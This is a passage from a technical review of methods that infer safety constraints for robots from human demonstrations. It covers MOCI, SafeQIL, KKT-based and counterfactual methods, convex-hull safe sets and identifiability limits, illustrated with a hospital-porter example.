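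Gaurav and colleagues suggest that future methods could use a probabilistic budget, which requires the cost to stay within a limit with at least a certain probability. This controls how often violations happen, while a budget on the average cost also depends on how large they are. Suppose the limit is 3 units of energy per trip. If half of all trips use 1 unit and half use 5, the average is within the limit, but only half the trips are. If 99% of trips use nothing and 1% use 1,000 units, 99% of trips are within the limit, but the average is 10.

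In early tests in 2022, on two small grids and two versions of a cart-balancing task, the method recovered the constraint with a mean squared error of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Malik and colleagues' method. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledged that the older method might have needed more careful tuning for each task.

### Porters with different tastes

All these methods can go wrong if they treat a mixed group of demonstrators as one person. Suppose three routes take equally long, one entirely outdoors, one entirely indoors, and one half and half. Half the porters always walk outdoors and the other half always walk indoors, so on average they spend half their time outside. The only maximum-entropy model with a single set of weights that matches this average gives each route a probability of one third. Because nobody takes the mixed route, a constraint learner would then ban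 it, which raises the log-likelihood by 0.41 per demonstration. A model with two groups, each with a strong preference, would already give the mixed route a probability near zero, so the learner would have no reason to ban it.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, May 2026) presents MOCI, a method for such groups. It assumes that each group has its own weights on a shared list of features, that all groups obey the same bans, and that the trips are not labelled by group. Unlike the original method, it learns the reward weights as well as the bans.

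MOCI uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing which group each demonstration came from and improving the model of each group. Suppose the current model has two equally large groups of porters. One likes fresh air and treats the 12-minute courtyard route as if it took 8 minutes, while the other hates rain and treats it as if it took 17. With the ward excluded, the expectation step gives a courtyard trip a 99.9% chance of coming from the first group and a trip round the building an 89% chance of coming from the second.

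In the maximisation step, the learner updates the size of each group and its reward weights, counting each trip in proportion to the probability that it came from that group. It then bans places one at a time, each time choosing the place no demonstrator visited whose ban most improves the fit across all the groups, until the improvement falls below a threshold. The learner repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving.

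Shah and colleagues illustrated MOCI on a 6-by-6 grid with water that nobody could enter. They combined ten trajectories from an expert who liked grass with ten from one who liked rocks, and removed the labels. MOCI recovered the two main preferences and the bans on water. It also wrongly banned several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited, a kind of mistake the original search makes too.

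MOCI also learned that both experts disliked water, but this adds little information beyond the ban. Once all the water is banned, neither the experts nor the model's predicted trips enter it, so the weight on water stays where earlier rounds of fitting left it.

On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural one. If every cell is either banned or permitted, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of 25, and an error of 0.25 means about six. MOCI took just over twice as long as the maximum-likelihood method, but about a thirteenth as long as the neural one.

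Grouping does not seem to explain much of this improvement. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with a single group on 50 sets of demonstrations from two kinds of expert. Its average error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two groups, which is a small difference relative to the variation between sets. Two groups fitted the trajectories slightly better, but the share of bans that were false was similar, at about 13% for two groups and 14% for one. Much of MOCI's advantage may therefore come from fitting the reward to the demonstrations, whereas the older methods take the reward as given. Grouping may have helped little because the grids contained few routes like the half-and-half one, which only a model with separate groups can explain without a ban.

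MOCI also shares two limitations with earlier methods. It can infer bans only on places that no demonstrator visited, so a single emergency trip to the ward still rules out a ban there. It also cannot infer budgets. In addition, the user must specify the number of groups.

### Staying near what the expert did

Papadopoulos and Vouros's SafeQIL trains a cautious policy without trying to identify the constraints. One network estimates how likely each state is to belong with the demonstrations. The agent earns the normal task reward in familiar states and receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones, with larger penalties for less familiar states. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar demonstrated one. An agent that strays still gains by returning to familiar states, whereas a method that judges whole trajectories may treat the entire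 trajectory as a failure once the agent has strayed.

The SafeQIL experiments used four simulated tasks, each with 40 demonstrations that people recorded with a keyboard. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode for SafeQIL, VICRL, a standard learner that ignores safety, and the human demonstrators.

| Task | SafeQIL: reward, cost | VICRL: reward, cost | No safety training: reward, cost | Humans: reward, cost |
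|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced costs by 30% to 92% compared with the learner that ignored safety. VICRL, which infers constraints, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than such methods. The difference was clear only in the circling task, because the results for the button and pushing tasks varied widely across the three training runs. SafeQIL earned more reward than VICRL on those two tasks, though its average reward was negative. The human demonstrators had no violations, and on most tasks none of the learned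 policies came close to that.

SafeQIL also combines safety and reward in a single value estimate. A hospital could use it to train a delivery robot but would not get a list of constraints that a nurse could check or that another robot could use for a different task.

### Comparing the methods

The published scores are not a reliable way to rank the methods. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran Malik and colleagues' method with two sets of training settings, and its cost in the circling task was 178 with one and 34 with the other. That gap is larger than most gaps between methods in their experiments. A new method's advantage may therefore partly reflect how well its developers tuned the older ones.

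Comparing the methods' assumptions is more useful for choosing between them. A table of 18 entries in Liu and colleagues' survey classifies methods by whether they handle continuous spaces, random outcomes, several demonstrators, and demonstrations that cover only part of the environment. Most handle continuous spaces and random outcomes. Six are designed for partial coverage and four for several demonstrators, but none for both. MOCI, which came later, handles several demonstrators but still has trouble with partial coverage, as it wrongly bans some unvisited cells.

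## Inferring a constraint from better options that were declined

The likelihood methods can classify a courtyard as forbidden because nobody crossed it, even though the porters had no reason to cross it when their own route was faster. Another kind of inference uses only routes that are faster than the one the porters took. If porters want to save time but pass up a faster route, something on that route must be forbidden.

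Suppose the quickest way from the pharmacy to the laundry crosses three areas, a, b and c, and a porter takes a longer way. At least one of the three must be forbidden. This trip rules out only one of the eight possible combinations of forbidden areas, the one in which all three are permitted. On another errand, a porter passes through a and c, so both are permitted and b must be forbidden. Two trips are enough to identify the forbidden area without using probabilities, whereas a likelihood method would only rank the candidates.

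### Searching for cheaper paths

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this argument into an algorithm. It needs to know the cost that the demonstrator was minimising, such as time or distance, and how the robot or vehicle can move. The algorithm divides the map into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The values have to satisfy two conditions:

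sum of O(z) over the cells on each demonstrated path = 0

sum of O(z) over the cells on each cheaper path ≥ 1

An integer program, which is an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns, then looks for a set of forbidden cells that meets every condition.

The harder part is finding paths that score better than the demonstration, start and end in the right places, and are physically possible. Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, which treats a whole path as one point in a space with many dimensions. Starting from one better-scoring path, it repeatedly picks a random direction and moves a random distance that keeps the path physically possible and better-scoring than the demonstration.

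Most paths found this way reveal little about which cells are forbidden. If a better path crosses ten cells of unknown status, it rules out only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of allowed and forbidden cells. The algorithm therefore keeps most of the demonstration fixed and varies a short stretch. If the new path enters only one cell that the demonstration did not, that cell must be forbidden. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) uses the same technique but does not need the equations of motion in closed form.

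On a grid of 25 cells, with about 34 million possible forbidden sets, Chou and colleagues compared what a learner could conclude with and without the better paths that the demonstrator declined. After four demonstrations around a U-shaped obstacle, knowing only which cells were safe left 256 possible sets. Adding the declined paths left three, which differ only in whether they forbid one, the other, or both of two particular cells. No task on the grid has a better path that passes through just one of those two cells.

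Another test defined the cells as ranges of slope instead of places. A simulated robot crossed hilly ground and had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more, where it would slip. A single demonstration was enough to recover that limit exactly.

### What the search can guarantee

Several forbidden sets often fit the demonstrations, so Chou and colleagues test each cell separately. They declare the cell permitted and run the integer program again. If the program has no solution, they conclude that the cell is forbidden. This conclusion is always correct if the demonstrations are optimal, the grid lines follow the edges of the forbidden region, and the points sampled along each path do not skip any cells. If the points skip cells, the learner may also mark some permitted ground near the region as forbidden.

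This test can identify only the outer shell of a forbidden region, to a depth of one time step. To conclude that a particular point on a better path is forbidden, the learner has to know that all the other points are safe, so the forbidden point must be within one step of a safe one. A complete shell would keep a robot out, because the robot could not step over it, but the shell usually has gaps. Along a long straight wall, for example, no shorter path enters the region at just one point, so the learner can't be certain that any particular cell there is forbidden. Chou and colleagues fill such gaps by preferring smooth shapes. This made the maps more accurate in their experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to.

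### How a path reveals the constraint it presses on

A grid is impractical for a robot arm with seven joints. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) replaces both the grid and the sampled paths with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Under mild technical assumptions, these conditions hold for any path that no small change could improve. Such a path is like a string pulled tight around a post, with the post pushing back as hard as the string presses on it.

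Let c(ξ) be the cost of a path ξ, h(ξ) = 0 the known equations of motion, and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 the unknown constraint, whose shape depends on parameters θ. The conditions require numbers λ and ν, called multipliers, such that:

- The path obeys the rules: g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 and h(ξ) = 0.
- The constraint can push the path away from the forbidden region but cannot pull it in: λ ≥ 0.
- The constraint pushes only where the path touches it: λ · g(ξ, θ) = 0.
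- The forces balance: ∇c(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ, θ) + ν∇h(ξ) = 0.

Suppose a robot drives from (−3, 0) to (3, 0), on opposite sides of a ward, with distances in metres. A demonstrator chooses one waypoint (x, y) to minimise the sum of the squared lengths of the two legs, which is 2x² + 2y² + 18. With nothing in the way, the best waypoint would be (0, 0), but the demonstrator chose (0, 2). The gradient of the sum at (0, 2) is (0, 8), so a slightly lower waypoint would have reduced it. If the ward's edge is a horizontal line at height θ, the constraint is θ − y ≤ 0, with gradient (0, −1). Multiplying this gradient by the constraint's multiplier λ cancels the gradient of the sum when λ = 8. Since λ is not zero, the waypoint must lie on the edge, so θ = 2. If the demonstrator had chosen (0, 0), λ would be 0, which shows only that the edge is no higher than 0.

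Chou and colleagues search for values of θ and the multipliers that satisfy these conditions for every demonstration. If the assumed form of the constraint is right, the true θ is always among the solutions, so anything that holds for all the solutions is correct. A planner can then classify any point as certainly safe, certainly unsafe or undecided.

The conditions require less of the demonstrator than the 2018 algorithm does. A porter only has to take the best line along a chosen route, without comparing that route with every other, so the learner can conclude less. In the ward example, an infinitely thin wall at height 2 explains the waypoint as well as a whole ward does. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, the learner could establish a solid forbidden area if it assumed that the paths were the best possible, but no area if it assumed only that no small change would improve them.

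The method also tolerates some uncertainty about the cost. In one test, 20 cost weights were unknown except that they were positive and no greater than 5, and the method still recovered the whole constraint. In another, only two weights were unknown, but they could be negative, and the method learned nothing. With negative weights, the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path, which would explain the detours without any obstacle. The number of unknown weights therefore matters less than whether some choice of them could explain the detours without a constraint.

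The method took about 19 seconds to solve for 23 unknown limits on a simulated quadrotor's position, tilt, rotation and controls, using six computer-generated flights. It found the forbidden regions better than the 2019 sampling method did, even though the older method had the exact cost function and the new one had only a range for each weight.

### Choosing the most informative demonstration

A trip that touches no constraint reveals little about where the constraints are, so it makes sense to request trips that will touch one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point.

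They first find where the existing demonstrations touch the unknown constraint. At each time step, they set the constraint's multiplier to zero and check whether the other forces can still balance. In the ward example, a force of 8 is left over, so the path must be touching the constraint. The leftover force also shows which way the boundary faces. These contact points and directions are the data for the Gaussian process.

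The algorithm then draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each. It picks a start and a goal so that the optimal path between them is likely to touch the boundary at that point. The demonstrator provides a path between them, and the algorithm uses it to update the model. The algorithm tries one pair of endpoints suited to a boundary that bulges outwards and another suited to one that curves inwards, because the boundary's true shape is unknown.

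Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing the endpoints at random. On the hardest of three obstacles in a simulated vehicle task, their method classified 99.56% of test points correctly, against 94.92% for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the figures were 99.19% and 94.23%. Most of the improvement was near the boundaries. The method also made fewer errors on a real robot arm with seven joints, but Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for it because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

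The endpoints may themselves be unsafe, since the experiments required a probability of only 55%, or in some cases 30%, that an endpoint was safe. A hospital using this method would have to let porters refuse an errand that started inside the ward. A refusal would also be informative, but the algorithm learns only from completed trips.

### Hypothetical improvements from a learned model

Both KKT methods need equations of motion, which are often unavailable for complex robots. Methods based on reinforcement learning can work without them, but they usually explore by trial and error or learn from recorded behaviour that may include constraint violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) introduced Counterfactual KKT, which learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone.

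The method first trains a neural network to predict how the robot moves. It then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, makes 64 randomly altered versions of the actions in each, and uses the network to predict where they would lead. It compares the predicted reward of each version with that of the expert's own actions. Both totals include an estimate of the reward the robot could collect afterwards, because a shortcut may increase the reward over 24 steps but leave the robot in a bad position. The versions that score higher than the expert's actions serve as artificial examples of forbidden behaviour.

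Zhang and colleagues prove that a better version must break the constraint if the expert is the best possible and the predictions are exact. They don't expect either condition to hold exactly, so they checked the artificial examples against the true constraints on five simulated walking and running tasks. The table shows the share of examples that contained a violation, and the average number of violating steps per 1,000 for policies trained with the learned constraints and with those from ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from both expert demonstrations and possibly unsafe behaviour.

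| Task | Examples with a real violation | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 100% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant with limited joint speeds | 100% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper with a limited foot angle | 92.2% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah with a position limit | 95.3% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 100% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned and true forbidden regions in four two-dimensional mazes by dividing the area of the regions' overlap by the area of their union, so a perfect match would score 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425.

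The artificial examples are not enough by themselves. When Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint on them alone, it rejected every transition in a test set, although the true constraints permitted between 26% and 77%. A constraint learned from the KKT conditions alone permitted too much on four of the five tasks. When they used both, the share of transitions permitted was much closer to the correct one.

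The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. To train the final policies on the five tasks, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 recorded transitions from imperfect behaviour, after filtering out those that the learned constraint rejected. The method needs a known, differentiable reward. When they replaced this reward with a learned one, violations on the half-cheetah task rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Training the learned reward to match the true reward's gradients reduced violations to 51.

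### Demonstrators who are merely suboptimal

Suppose the hospital opens a corridor that cuts the trip to 9 minutes, but the porters, out of habit, keep taking the 10-minute route round the building. From a single trip, the 2018 algorithm concludes that part of the corridor is forbidden. Under the maximum-entropy model, with the ward already excluded, the same trip would raise the odds that the corridor is banned by a factor of only about 3.4. Inference from declined options reaches firm conclusions quickly because it assumes that people never miss an improvement, and its conclusions are equally firm when that assumption is false.

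Other demonstrations sometimes reveal the mistake. If a porter takes 12 minutes to cross the courtyard when the way round the building takes 10, this implies that the way round is forbidden. But other porters use it, so no set of forbidden cells fits all the records. Chou and colleagues resolve such conflicts by discarding the better path when a demonstration shows that the supposedly forbidden cell is safe. Their method then treats the way round as allowed, but still treats the new corridor as forbidden because nobody has used it.

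They also allow for a demonstrator whose cost is up to 1 + δ times the lowest possible. A demonstration of cost c then proves only that paths costing less than c/(1 + δ) are unsafe. With δ at 0.2, a 10-minute trip rules out only routes faster than 8.3 minutes, so the corridor is no longer ruled out, but the 4-minute ward route still is. With δ at 1.5, the ward route is no longer ruled out either. The courtyard trips show that δ must be at least 0.2, but the records don't show that 0.2 is enough. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) likewise assumes a known reward and demonstrations that are safe and suboptimal only to a limited degree.

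A less strict version assigns each lower-cost path a probability of being unsafe. Using demonstrations from people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues set this probability to one for any path whose cost was below 90% of the demonstrated path's, and lowered it steadily to zero as the cost rose to 100%. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they had expected because some of the labels would be wrong.

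The KKT conditions expose only some mistakes. If the demonstrator in the ward example drifts sideways to (0.3, 2), the gradient of the cost becomes (1.2, 8). A horizontal edge cannot balance the sideways component of 1.2, so the learner can detect that something is wrong. But if the demonstrator keeps half a metre clear of the ward and chooses (0, 2.5), the conditions hold exactly with λ = 10 and θ = 2.5. The learner then places the edge half a metre too far out, and only a path that passes closer to the ward would correct it. Careful people leave a margin near hazards, so this error is likely to be common.

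For imperfect demonstrations, Chou and colleagues look for the constraint that leaves the smallest total imbalance. They can't guarantee the result, because a small imbalance need not mean that the path was nearly optimal, but the method can still work well. In virtual reality, they recorded five imperfect human demonstrations for a simulated robot bartender, whose arm had to avoid the furniture, keep drinks upright and respect the customer's personal space. The method recovered the whole constraint, which had 15 unknown parameters. The sampling method's accuracy dipped at times because some of the better-scoring paths it found were actually safe.

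Zhang and colleagues ran a test in which the form of the constraint was known and each task had one demonstration. The robot was not allowed to go further back than −3. The recovered limit was −2.98 for the half-cheetah but −2.05 for the ant, which wrongly ruled out almost a full unit of permitted positions. The ant's demonstration also fitted the KKT conditions less well, as we would expect if it was further from optimal.

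### A safe set that needs no rewards

If the learner doesn't know what the demonstrators wanted, it can't tell which of the options they declined were better. Lindner and colleagues rely only on what the demonstrators did. They assume that all demonstrators satisfy the same unknown budget constraints and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. If two porters each keep within a budget on average, a robot that copies one of them on some days and the other on the rest also keeps within it on average.

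Suppose one porter averages 2 minutes per trip near sleeping patients and 8 in the public lobby, a second averages 6 and 2, and a third averages 1 and 1. A robot that averages 3 minutes near patients and 4 in the lobby must be within the limits, because some mixture of the three porters has the same averages. The averages that such mixtures can produce form the convex hull of the porters' feature averages, here a triangle with the porters at its corners. For a new task, the robot maximises its reward while staying inside the hull. This is an ordinary constrained MDP, with one budget for each side of the triangle.

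A robot that spends only half a minute in each place falls outside the triangle, although most people would call it the safest of all. The learner does not assume that less time is safer, so it cannot rule out a minimum time. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe. For any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and limits under which every demonstration is optimal but that policy breaks a limit. The set is this small because the learner assumes so little, and knowing which features are harmful, for example, would justify a larger one.

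This guarantee holds even if the porters are suboptimal, as long as their trips stay within the limits. Near-optimal demonstrations matter only for performance. If the porters have varied aims and pursue them well, the hull eventually grows large enough to contain the best safe policy for the kinds of task they perform.

In grid tests, Lindner and colleagues' method stayed safe even when the goals or the randomness of the moves changed, while none of the three IRL baselines learned safe policies. In a driving simulator, the method learned constraints from cars turning left or right at a junction and applied them to a car going straight on. The car stayed safe, but the method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When it could not find a policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction.

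For porters who never enter the ward, the average number of ward entries is zero throughout the hull, so the robot never enters either. But if nobody crosses the courtyard, the robot is not allowed to cross it, which is the same kind of false ban that the likelihood methods produce. The guarantee also depends on every demonstrator being safe. If one porter runs through the ward in an emergency on one trip in 1,000, the hull includes that average, and the robot may enter the ward that often too.

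## What demonstrations cannot settle about a constraint

Suppose 100 porters all go round the building, and none crosses the courtyard or enters the ward. Scobee and Sastry's search, at its usual threshold, bans both places. Chou and colleagues' method bans only the ward, because the courtyard was slower than the route the porters took. Lindner and colleagues' method infers no bans but still keeps the robot out of both places. The results differ because the methods fill gaps in the evidence with different assumptions, and another 100 trips on the same errand would leave most of those gaps.

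### A ban or a high price

On a normal day, cutting through the ward saves 6 minutes, so porters who refuse to do it show only that their penalty for entering, if it is finite, is above 6 minutes. The fitted penalty keeps growing as records accumulate, but that growth is not evidence of a ban. Learning more requires seeing porters turn down a larger saving. During the building works, the ward route saves 36 minutes. If the penalty were 20 minutes, the maximum-entropy model would give each of the two 40-minute detours a chance of about one in nine million, so a single detour all but rules out that penalty.

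The detour does not rule out a penalty of 50 minutes for entry, and no number of refusals can show that the porters would turn down every time saving, however large. A single deliberate entry to save time, however, would show that they do not treat entry as strictly forbidden. In practice, the robot needs to know only whether the penalty exceeds the largest saving it will ever face. If no detour in the hospital can take longer than 60 minutes, a porter's refusal to save 56 minutes answers that question for every choice between routes with certain outcomes.

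Small risks can test how strongly porters avoid a ward when a long enough detour would be impractical. Suppose a lift saves 1 minute but opens into the ward once in 1,000 rides. Porters who know the risk and weigh it in proportion will take the lift if the longest detour they would accept to avoid the ward is under 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. If they refuse the lift, they would accept a longer detour than that. But a porter who takes the lift might still obey a rule against walking in at the ward door. To distinguish a ban from a strict priority, the hospital would need a compulsory delivery with every other route closed.

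### The canteen and the speed limit

Porters going from the pharmacy to the theatres never pass the canteen. The hospital has no rule against it, but the demonstrations would look the same if it had one. A single delivery to the canteen would show that porters are allowed there. Kim and colleagues point out that demonstrations cannot distinguish between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. MOCI's false bans arose from this ambiguity.

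The opposite mistake is to miss a rule that never affects the demonstrations. Suppose the hospital limits trolleys to 6 km/h, but the porters' trolleys cannot go faster than 5 km/h. The porters' trips would be the same without the limit, so a robot that learned from them and could travel at 10 km/h would break it. The demonstrations could reveal the limit only if the hospital gave a porter a faster trolley and a reason to hurry.

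A learner that forbids whatever it has not seen gets the canteen wrong, and one that forbids only what it must gets the speed limit wrong. Yue, Li and Liu (2025), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take the second course and define exactly which costs the evidence requires. For every state and action, they compare the expected reward of taking that action once and then following the expert with the expected reward of following the expert throughout. They make the same comparison for costs. A cost function is feasible if:

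- an action the expert takes has the same expected cost as the expert's policy;
- an action the expert avoids, although it would earn more, has a higher expected cost;
- an action the expert avoids, and which would earn no more, does not have a higher expected cost.

The definition applies to total bans, and to positive budgets if the expert never randomises. For the 100 porters, turning towards the ward would save 6 minutes, so it must have a positive cost, which can be of any size. Turning towards the courtyard would lose 2 minutes, so its cost is zero. The third condition is a preference for the smallest explanation, and the porters' behaviour doesn't prove it. In two of the four grids that Yue, Li and Liu tested, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some true constraints had no effect on the expert's best route. The learned policies still approached the expert's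 reward and cost, so nobody would notice the missing constraints until the task changed.

In 2024 Yue, Li and Liu wrote that a path with the same reward as the expert's must break a constraint if it does not overlap with the expert's path, but their later poster says that it may or may not break one. The correction is right for a perfect optimiser, who can choose between equal routes by habit. A maximum-entropy demonstrator would use two equal routes equally often, so the chance of avoiding a particular one 20 times in a row is about one in a million. An unused 10-minute corridor is therefore uninformative if we model the porters as perfect optimisers, but strongly suggests a constraint if we model them as maximum-entropy demonstrators.

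### When the reward is unknown too

In every example so far, the learner knows the porters' reward. Suppose instead that it does not know whether porters must spend 8 minutes putting on gowns before entering the ward. If they must, the ward route takes 12 minutes, and time alone explains why they go round. Otherwise, something else is keeping them out. Dropping any gown requirement would distinguish the two explanations, since porters who only cared about time would then start using the ward.

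The ambiguity remains even if someone tells the learner what the constraint is. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with one decision and two actions, worth 0 and 2. A maximum-entropy agent would choose the better action 88% of the time, but the constraint caps this at 75%. A learner that ignores the cap infers from the 75% that the better action is worth about 1.1 more. A learner that knows about the cap can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1. It could be 2 or 20, because the cap would hold the agent at 75% either way.

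Their general theorem describes every reward that fits an expert under known budgets. Starting from one such reward, the learner can add any positive multiple of the cost of a constraint whose budget the expert has used up. It can also apply potential shaping, which adds a bonus for leaving each state and subtracts the next state's discounted bonus on arrival, leaving the differences between policies' returns unchanged. For maximum-entropy experts, these are the only changes that preserve the fit. Some other models of the expert give certain actions zero probability, and the learner can then also lower the rewards of those actions.

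A learned reward is useful in a new environment only if all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same behaviour there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this holds for all small changes in the transition probabilities and for all constraint budgets only if the learner has found the true reward up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the expert is optimal for some reward the learner considers, and that the model of the expert gives every action a nonzero probability, as maximum entropy models do. If there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of state and action, the learner can never find the true reward up to a constant. It can if the possible rewards are restricted so that none except zero is a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. Checking this requires knowing the constraints and the transition probabilities.

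They tested the result on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas, using the expert's exact behaviour instead of samples. A reward with 20 adjustable weights, one for each edge cell, met the condition, but a reward with a weight for every cell did not. The table shows how far the learned behaviour was from the expert's, measured by the share of time spent on each state and action, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (the largest possible difference).

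| Learner | Weights | Error with the original budgets | Error with the budgets lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | 20 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Knows the constraints | 36 | 0.000002 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the constraints | 20 | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the constraints | 36 | 0.009 | 0.28 |

Among the learners that ignored the constraints, the more flexible one fitted the original behaviour ten times better because it had enough weights to imitate the restrictions by assigning low rewards. It did slightly worse once the restrictions were removed. A good fit in the original setting therefore did not show that the learner had separated what the expert wanted from what it was forbidden to do.

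### Forbidden states and points of no return

Demonstrations can leave the scope of a constraint ambiguous even when the reward is known and they cover everywhere that is safe to go. Suppose a one-way airlock leads only into the ward. Porters who obey the ban on entering the ward never enter the airlock either, although the rule doesn't mention it. Their behavior therefore doesn't show whether the rule covers the ward alone or the airlock as well. The distinction matters only if someone adds a second exit to the airlock.

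Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint learners generally recover the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened. The tube also includes every state from which the agent can no longer avoid the harm. An expert who never fails never enters the tube, so the best policy that avoids the failure set is also the best policy that avoids the tube. Safe demonstrations are therefore the same under both constraints.

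Their main theorem concerns a learner that starts with no constraint and compares how often it and the expert visit each state. The learned cost of a state is the logarithm of the learner's visit frequency divided by the expert's. Since a maximum-entropy learner has some chance of visiting any state, the cost is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. If the expert is noisy enough to visit every state outside the tube, the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube. The theorem also assumes that the learner solves each step exactly. Demonstrations from many tasks can replace the noisy expert, provided that the tasks share their states, dynamics and constraint and together cover the safe states.

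A car approaching a wall shows why this matters. At v metres per second, a car that brakes at b metres per second squared needs

v² / (2b)

metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, strong brakes (b = 8) need 25 metres and weak brakes (b = 4) need 50. Demonstrations in the car with strong brakes never include a speed of 20 less than 25 metres from the wall, so the learner marks that combination as forbidden. The wall itself is still 25 metres away, and at a crawl the same car can safely stop a metre from it.

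If the demonstrations come from the weak car, the learned constraint makes the strong car slow down 25 metres too early. If the strong car starts 40 metres away at 20 metres per second, no policy satisfies the constraint, even though the car could easily stop.

When a constraint learned from the strong car is applied to the weak one, the danger depends on how the robot uses the constraint. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the weak car is outside the learned set but will hit the wall. A check on the current state alone would miss this, but a planner that looks ahead would predict that the car must soon enter the learned set, and would brake 50 metres from the wall. Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle makes a clumsier one too cautious. That does not follow if the first vehicle can do everything the second can. The more agile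 vehicle could then follow any path that keeps the clumsier one safe for ever, so no such path passes through a state from which the more agile vehicle is bound to fail. A planner that looks ahead can therefore avoid those states without ruling out any path that is safe for the clumsier vehicle.

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version had about twice as much control over speed and steering as the other. Using about 200 pairs of starting points and goals for each version, they compared the learned sets with tubes computed numerically. The sets resembled the tubes, with errors that Qadri and colleagues attributed to gaps in the demonstrations. The more agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself. Earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which may be why they seemed to recover the failure set.

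To recover the failure set in general, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids, but they have not tested this. With the two cars, the overlap is the strong car's set, so the weak car adds nothing. Adding a car that brakes at 16 metres per second squared would shrink the forbidden distance at 20 metres per second to 12.5 metres, so the overlap would still forbid states short of the wall. Vehicles with different strengths, such as one with better brakes and one with better steering, should help more. Another suggestion is to let the constraint depend only on features that mean the same for every vehicle. If the learner may use distance but not speed, one car that drives slowly up to the wall shows that short distances are permitted.

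The tube is the more useful result for some purposes, such as training a filter that corrects a controller's unsafe actions, because the filter has to intervene before failure is inevitable. Yang and Sibai (2025) use the learned set to train such a filter in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. In four simulated tasks, it did about as well as a filter trained with the true safety labels. They warn that the learned set will be too large if the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, as in the courtyard problem.

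### How many errands are enough

Demonstrations of several errands can resolve much of this ambiguity, since the canteen is out of the way on one trip and the destination on another. Kim and colleagues assume that the tasks have different, known rewards but share the same constraint and dynamics. For each task, their algorithm finds the best policy under its current estimate of the constraint. It then looks for the single constraint that most penalises all these policies relative to the experts', and repeats both steps.

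Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which this works for new tasks. The first lets the learner identify the constraint exactly except for its scale. It requires as many experts as there are combinations of state and action, so a map with 100 places and four moves needs 400 experts. Every expert must be optimal, each must have given up some reward because of the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding, because a robot needs to know the constraint only where its tasks might take it.

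The second condition asks for enough tasks drawn at random from the same source as the future ones. Leaving aside a constant, the number of tasks is

log(F / δ) × (2T)² / ε²

where F is the number of candidate constraints, δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, T the length of a task in steps and ε the error allowed per step. If the true constraint is among the candidates, the experts obey it on average and the agent can satisfy every candidate, then the learned policies are nearly as safe and as rewarding as the experts'. The excess violation is at most 3εT, plus a term that shrinks with further training. To keep 3εT below one violation on 20-step tasks, the formula gives 5.8 million tasks even before the logarithm. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so the robot could still break the rule on a rare errand.

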